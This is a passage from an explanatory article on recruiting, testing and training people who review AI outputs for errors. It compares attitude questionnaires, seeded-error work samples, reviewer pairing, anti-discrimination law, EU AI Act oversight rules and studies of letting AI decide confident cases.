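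If scores follow a normal curve and the employer hires the best 20%, the people hired average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean (their mean standard score). The spread is the standard deviation of performance, here an invented 20 percentage points in the share of errors caught. If scores correlate 0.15 with performance, hiring this way raises the average share caught by 0.15 × 1.40 × 20 = 4.2 points. With a correlation of 0.40, the gain is 11.2 points.

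In the emissions experiment, missed-error rates had a spread of about 26 points, so hiring the most sceptical fifth would have lowered the rate by about 5.5 points. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, they would catch two or three more errors in every 1,000 outputs but also raise roughly 20 more false flags. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the break-even calculation for the job.

Selecting reviewers by attitude also costs money. Beck and colleagues paid £0.75 for each completed attitude survey, and 39% of the people surveyed came back to check figures. To recruit one reviewer from the most sceptical fifth at those rates, an employer would have to survey about 13 people, at a cost of £9.60. Reviewers earned £1.95 for checking ten tables, so the same £9.60 would pay for nearly five more of them. The cost of a short questionnaire is trivial when an employer is filling a permanent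 job, but it makes more sense to pay for extra reviewers for an hour of online work.

### Candidates who know which attitude is wanted

The correlation of 0.15 comes from people who had no reason to lie, because the attitude survey and the checking task looked like unrelated jobs. Job applicants would soon work out what the employer wanted, and could easily pretend to disagree with a statement such as "artificial intelligence will improve the world." The preferred answer is even more obvious for the more specific statements about monitoring that Merritt and colleagues wrote, since few applicants for a checking job would agree that constant monitoring is a waste of time.

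A few fakers can greatly reduce the expected gain because they rank at the top. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 places, and 10 of them, all average at catching errors, give the most sceptical answers possible. They take 10 of the places, the 10 most sceptical honest applicants take the rest, and the expected gain falls from 4.2 points to about 2.6. With 20 such fakers, every place goes to a faker and the expected gain falls to zero.

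Beck and colleagues cite a paper on this problem in online studies, *Lie for a Dime* by Chandler and Paolacci (2017). According to its subtitle, most answers to a screening question can be honest while most of the people who get into the study are impostors. This happens when few people qualify, because even a small share of liars among everyone else can outnumber them.

The researchers hid the purpose of the questionnaire. An employer would find it hard to justify misleading job applicants in the same way, and European data protection law generally requires employers to tell applicants why they are collecting their answers.

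### Testing candidates on seeded errors

Candidates can pretend to distrust AI on a questionnaire. The obvious alternative is a work sample, which they can't fake in this way because they have to find seeded errors in outputs, such as a figure from the wrong column.

Research on hiring supports work samples, though less strongly than it once did. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) put the average correlation with job performance at 0.33 for work samples and 0.19 for conscientiousness questionnaires. With the invented spread of 20 points, these correlations would give gains of 9.2 and 5.3 points. The comparison is only a rough guide, because conscientiousness isn't an attitude toward AI and most of the jobs studied weren't checking jobs.

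The emissions data allow a more direct estimate. If luck accounts for two thirds of the variance in missed errors, real differences between people account for the other third, a spread of about 15 points. Luck matters less in a test with more errors. If a test with four errors has a reliability of one third, a test with n errors of the same kind has a reliability of n / (n + 8). The highest possible correlation between test scores and people's long-run catch rates is the square root of the reliability.

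| Seeded errors in the test | Reliability | Highest possible correlation | Gain from hiring the best 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 12 points |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 16 points |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 18 points |
| 40 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 19 points |

These gains are upper limits because they assume that people work just as they did in the test, and candidates who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than they would in their ordinary work. Even if the test worked only half as well as the table implies, using four seeded errors would gain about 6 points, slightly more than the attitude questionnaire, and using twenty would gain about 9.

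A good test also needs plenty of correct outputs, since otherwise a candidate could pass by flagging everything. It should include the kinds of error that matter in the job. In the emissions experiment, 82% of reviewers caught garbled digits but only 31% caught a broken definition rule, so a test made up of garbled digits would help little in finding people who notice the second kind of error. Candidates who take the test at home could ask a chatbot for the answers.

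Seeding errors into ordinary work avoids some of these problems. Airports do this by inserting images of fictional weapons into the X-ray images that bag screeners check. Beck and colleagues suggest that future experiments similarly spread deliberately wrong items through the task rather than placing them only at the start. If 2% of outputs are seeded errors, a reviewer who checks 2,000 outputs sees 40 of them, which is enough for a reasonably reliable score. The employer has to remove every seeded error before anyone uses the data. Seeding also raises the error rate that reviewers experience, which may keep them alert.

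### Mixing attitudes

Ideally, Beck and colleagues would have employers measure relevant attitudes in advance and choose a diverse group rather than only sceptics. Since employers often can't do this, or don't know beforehand which attitudes matter, the researchers suggest routinely recording demographics and recruiting a large and varied group as the second-best option. Demographics would then stand in for unmeasured attitudes.

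One of their reasons is that AI researchers currently evaluate AI systems themselves. These researchers probably like AI more than most people do, so they may overlook errors. The worry is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. To support the claim about researchers' attitudes, Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Birhane and others on the values expressed in machine-learning research, not a survey of researchers. AI researchers also know a lot about how models fail, and that knowledge could outweigh the effect of their enthusiasm. The emissions experiment did not compare AI researchers with other reviewers.

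Another reason is that disagreement can be informative. When reviewers disagree about an item, or many of them get it wrong, Beck and colleagues advise treating this as a sign that the item is difficult or ambiguous, not as noise. For example, the 79% of reviewers who wrongly flagged the BlackBerry table were struggling with a real complication in emissions accounting. Reviewers who all think alike would produce fewer such signs.

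But demographics are a poor stand-in for attitudes. In the sample Stein and colleagues used to test this, age and sex explained only 2% of the variance in attitudes toward AI. Nearly all the variation was among people of the same age and sex, so any fairly large group of reviewers will include both sceptics and enthusiasts without special recruitment.

Beck and colleagues scored reviewers individually, so their experiment doesn't show how a mixed group would perform. Suppose the two invented reviewers both check every output, and a flag from either is enough to stop it. The sceptic flags 75% of wrong outputs and 35% of right ones, while the favourable reviewer flags 65% and 25%. If their judgments are independent, both miss 0.25 × 0.35 = 8.75% of errors, so together they catch 91%. But both accept only 0.65 × 0.75 = 48.75% of right outputs, so together they falsely flag 51% of them.

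| Pair | Errors caught if either flag counts | Right outputs falsely flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Two sceptics | 94% | 58% |
| Sceptic and favourable reviewer | 91% | 51% |
| Two favourable reviewers | 88% | 44% |

If 5% of outputs are wrong, the mixed pair catches 46 of the 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, compared with 37 or 38 for the sceptic alone. The pair also flags 487 correct outputs, 154 more than the sceptic does, so someone has to recheck more than half of all outputs. If the employer acts only when both reviewers flag an output, false flags drop to 9%, but the pair catches only 49% of errors, fewer than either reviewer would alone.

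All three pairs have a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.3, compared with 1.06 for one reviewer. A second reviewer helps, but just as much when both people have the same attitude. Mixing attitudes would help more only if sceptics and enthusiasts missed different errors, and Beck and colleagues didn't report which errors each group missed.

Assuming that reviewers miss errors independently is also too optimistic, because they tend to miss the same hard ones. Suppose the four wrong figures in the emissions task included one garbled figure, one from the wrong year, one from the wrong scope and one that broke a definition rule. At the reported catch rates, a typical reviewer would catch 67% of them. If all four were equally hard to catch, two reviewers would catch 89% between them. Accounting for the differences in difficulty lowers this to 85%, and the pair would still miss nearly half of the errors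 that break a definition rule. On the BlackBerry table, at least one of the two would wrongly flag the figure 96% of the time. For errors like these, an employer would do better to add someone who understands emissions accounting than a second crowdworker with a different opinion of AI.

### Selecting by age, sex or ethnicity

Age is a poor basis for choosing reviewers, even though people aged 35 to 54 did better than younger people in the emissions experiment. If reviewers under 35 miss 30% of errors, those aged 35 to 54 miss about 26%, which is a small difference compared with the variation between individuals. If true miss rates among people of the same age vary with a spread of 15 points, a randomly chosen reviewer under 35 would still be better than a randomly chosen one aged 35 to 54 about 43% of the time. The ethnic differences were larger, but they are no better as a basis for hiring,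 because other differences between the groups could explain them and an employer can assess the relevant skills directly.

The law rules out most policies of choosing reviewers by demographic group. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employers from choosing workers by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It makes a narrow exception where sex, religion or national origin is a genuine qualification for the job, but none for race. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 bans employers from rejecting people aged 40 and over because they are older. Federal law allows employers to prefer older workers to younger ones, though some states protect younger workers too.

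European Union law protects people of any age from discrimination in employment. Directive 2000/78 covers age, Directive 2000/43 covers racial or ethnic origin, and Directive 2006/54 covers sex. Employers can sometimes justify treating people differently by age if they have a legitimate aim and use proportionate means. A four-point gap in average catch rates is unlikely to justify this when a work sample would show how well each applicant catches errors.

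These rules also limit the second-best approach that Beck and colleagues propose. Researchers recruiting study participants can set quotas for age, sex and ethnicity, as the emissions survey did to match the US population. But an employer who turns down an applicant to balance a team by race or sex is selecting by race or sex. Advertising more widely to attract varied applicants carries much less legal risk.

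A questionnaire about AI can disadvantage a protected group even though it doesn't mention one. This is called disparate impact in US law and indirect discrimination in EU law. Under Title VII, an employer whose test has this effect must show that the test is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, an applicant can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative that disadvantages the group less. Under the EU directives, the test must be an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

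Even very small differences in attitude between groups can lead to evidence of adverse impact in hiring. Stein and colleagues found a small, non-significant correlation between sex and attitude (−0.09, with women less favourable). If it held among equal numbers of male and female applicants, hiring the most sceptical fifth would mean hiring 22.5% of the women and 17.5% of the men. The men's rate would be 78% of the women's, and a rule of thumb in the US government's Uniform Guidelines of 1978 treats a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. Hiring the most favourable fifth would put women at the same disadvantage. Since older people tend to be a little more sceptical, hiring sceptics could also disadvantage younger applicants, which matters more under EU law than under US federal law.

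An employer would struggle to defend such a questionnaire, because its link with performance is weak and a seeded-error test would probably predict performance better. A work sample such as this test can also have an adverse impact, but its relevance to the job is much easier to show. Enforcement in the US has weakened because the president ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The statute remains in force, and applicants can still sue.

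### What EU law requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, law enforcement and health care. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, overseers should detect errors, discriminatory results and other outputs that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 14 requires providers to design the systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override an output. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but neither article mentions attitudes toward AI.

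These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

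The Act requires more than one reviewer in one case. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. A flag from either reviewer is therefore enough to stop anyone acting on the match, which makes sense where a false match could lead to the wrong person being arrested.

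The In-Mind article gives reasons to doubt that oversight will work as the Act intends. In its example, a diagnostic AI is right in 90% of cases and the doctors overseeing it are right in 80%. The question is how often the doctors could tell which of the AI's outputs are wrong. If each case has two possible diagnoses, and the AI and the doctors make errors independently, they disagree in 26% of cases. The AI is right in 69% of those disagreements, so a doctor who overrode it every time would make the results worse. Overseers need a way to tell which disagreements to act on, which a general distrust of AI doesn't provide.

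### Teaching people to check AI

Training might improve a reviewer's judgment without limiting who can do the job, but short lessons have had mixed results.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a short text on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen spent around four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, what mistakes it makes and how to use it well. The other 17 read only a general introduction. All 36 then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong, and chose whether to use each answer.

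| | Introduction only | AI literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 56% | 49% |
| Right answers rejected | 19% | 37% |

The increase in rejected right answers was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but the drop in accepted wrong answers was not. Puppart and Aru give a p-value of 0.236 for the drop, which matches a one-sided test; the usual two-sided value would be about 0.47. With so few students, the margin of error is about 20 points either way, so the text might have cut accepted errors substantially or made them more common. The title's claim that it "does not reduce" over-reliance is therefore stronger than the data support.

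If the results are taken at face value, the text made students more willing to reject ChatGPT's answers but no better at recognising errors. Puppart and Aru argue that it didn't create a general aversion to ChatGPT, because aversion should also have reduced the acceptance of wrong answers. But that acceptance did fall by 7 points, so their data don't rule aversion out. They also cite two earlier studies in which short texts reduced reliance on wrong advice.

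A longer and more practical lesson seems to have worked better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French students aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom attended a two-hour workshop. The students discussed typical faults in AI answers, then practised predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the response and revising the prompt. Two days later, all 116 solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

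Students who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, while the other students accepted 66.7%. They accepted good prompts nearly as often as the others (74.4% against 79.2%), so they were not just stricter about all prompts. After using an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Their judgments of the chatbot's responses also differed more between good and incomplete prompts, which suggests they were better at recognising poor answers.

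The comparison has weaknesses. The school timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, and 27 students who attended were absent for the test. The students took the test only two days after the workshop, and the effect may fade over time.

Before the science problems, Clerc and colleagues also gave the students a questionnaire on their views of generative AI. The answers did not reliably predict how students dealt with the chatbot or how well they solved the problems. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, students with more positive attitudes were worse at telling good prompts from incomplete ones. The questionnaire had not been validated for this age group, which may have hidden a real link in the newer study. The researchers recorded no demographics except school grade, so they couldn't test whether attitudes predicted better than age, sex or ethnicity.

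Telling people to be sceptical costs less than running a workshop, but it may do harm. TRR 318, a German research centre, reports that Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau gave people AI advice on classifying images and made the advice worse as the task went on. Calls for scepticism did not improve performance and tended to reduce it. General warnings helped in some of the tissue-sample experiments, where the samples were easy to check by eye.

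### Separating flagging from correcting

Reviewers who had to type in corrections flagged fewer figures, so Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether figures are right and another correct those that the first group flags.

They did not test this arrangement, but their estimates suggest how much extra checking it would require. Suppose the typing requirement raises missed errors from 30% to 35% and lowers false flags from 35% to 28%. If 50 of 1,000 outputs contain errors, dropping the requirement for the first group would catch two or three more errors and send about 69 more outputs to the second group, or about 28 extra checks for each additional error caught. The second group would also have to remember that over 90% of the flagged figures are right, or it would start replacing correct figures with wrong ones.

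The maths puzzles give another reason to separate the jobs of flagging and correcting errors, because people often recognise a wrong answer without being able to find the right one. Puppart and Aru's students rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers 69 times, but in 47 of those cases they then chose another wrong answer. A reviewer who can't supply the correct value may still be useful for flagging errors if someone else corrects them.

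### Deciding which cases people see

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) examines which cases people should review. In the experiment, US adults recruited on Prolific judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. GPT-4o, without web access, had estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

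In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's probability. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%). But people and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI was completely unsure, at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by always following it.

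This suggested that the AI should decide the statements it is confident about and people should decide the rest. In the second stage, the researchers tested this rule and four others on a new group of people, who made 80,000 judgments. The table counts an automated decision as taking no human time.

| Who decides, and what people see | Accuracy | Average human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
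| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough probabilities | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about raised accuracy by 2.6 points (p < 0.001) and cut human time by more than half. Showing people the AI's probability for the remaining cases made no significant difference. In the emissions experiment, the sceptical half of reviewers were about 3 points more accurate than the favourable half, so hiring only sceptics would have raised average accuracy by about 1.5 points. The tasks are too different to compare these gains precisely, but letting the AI decide some cases also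 saves time and works with any staff.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested adapting the rule to each person. People's effort, accuracy on early statements and answers to comprehension questions predicted how well they did, but assigning cases according to these differences barely improved predicted accuracy. This result concerns how to divide cases among people, and an employer might still gain a lot by hiring only the most accurate ones.

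Their analysis of people's mistakes weakens the case for recruiting sceptics. People underused the AI's probabilities, mainly because they were too sure of their own judgment. Of the statements people called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to weight the AI's information properly would add only 0.1. Sceptics have no obvious advantage in a job like this, and testing how well candidates know the limits of their own judgment may be more useful than asking what they think of AI. Professionals may differ, since an earlier study by Agarwal and others found that radiologists underused AI because they gave its predictions too little weight, not because they were overconfident.

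As AI improves, there are fewer cases where people can improve on its answers. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, using web search. It correctly classified 86.4% of 5,000 sampled statements. The researchers predict accuracy would fall to 83.0% if people made every decision with the model's help. Under the best rule, people would decide 13.9% of the statements and raise accuracy only to 86.7%. Both predictions are based on how people responded to GPT-4o's probabilities in 2024, not on a new experiment. The model may be more accurate than its score suggests, because the researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors and attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

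Under the experiment's rule, the AI would accept, without human review, a statement it rated 75% likely to be true, and one in four such statements would be false. An employer for whom missed errors are expensive would have to send many more of the AI's confident cases to people. It would also need someone to check a random sample of the automated decisions, because the AI's probabilities could become inaccurate without any reviewer noticing.
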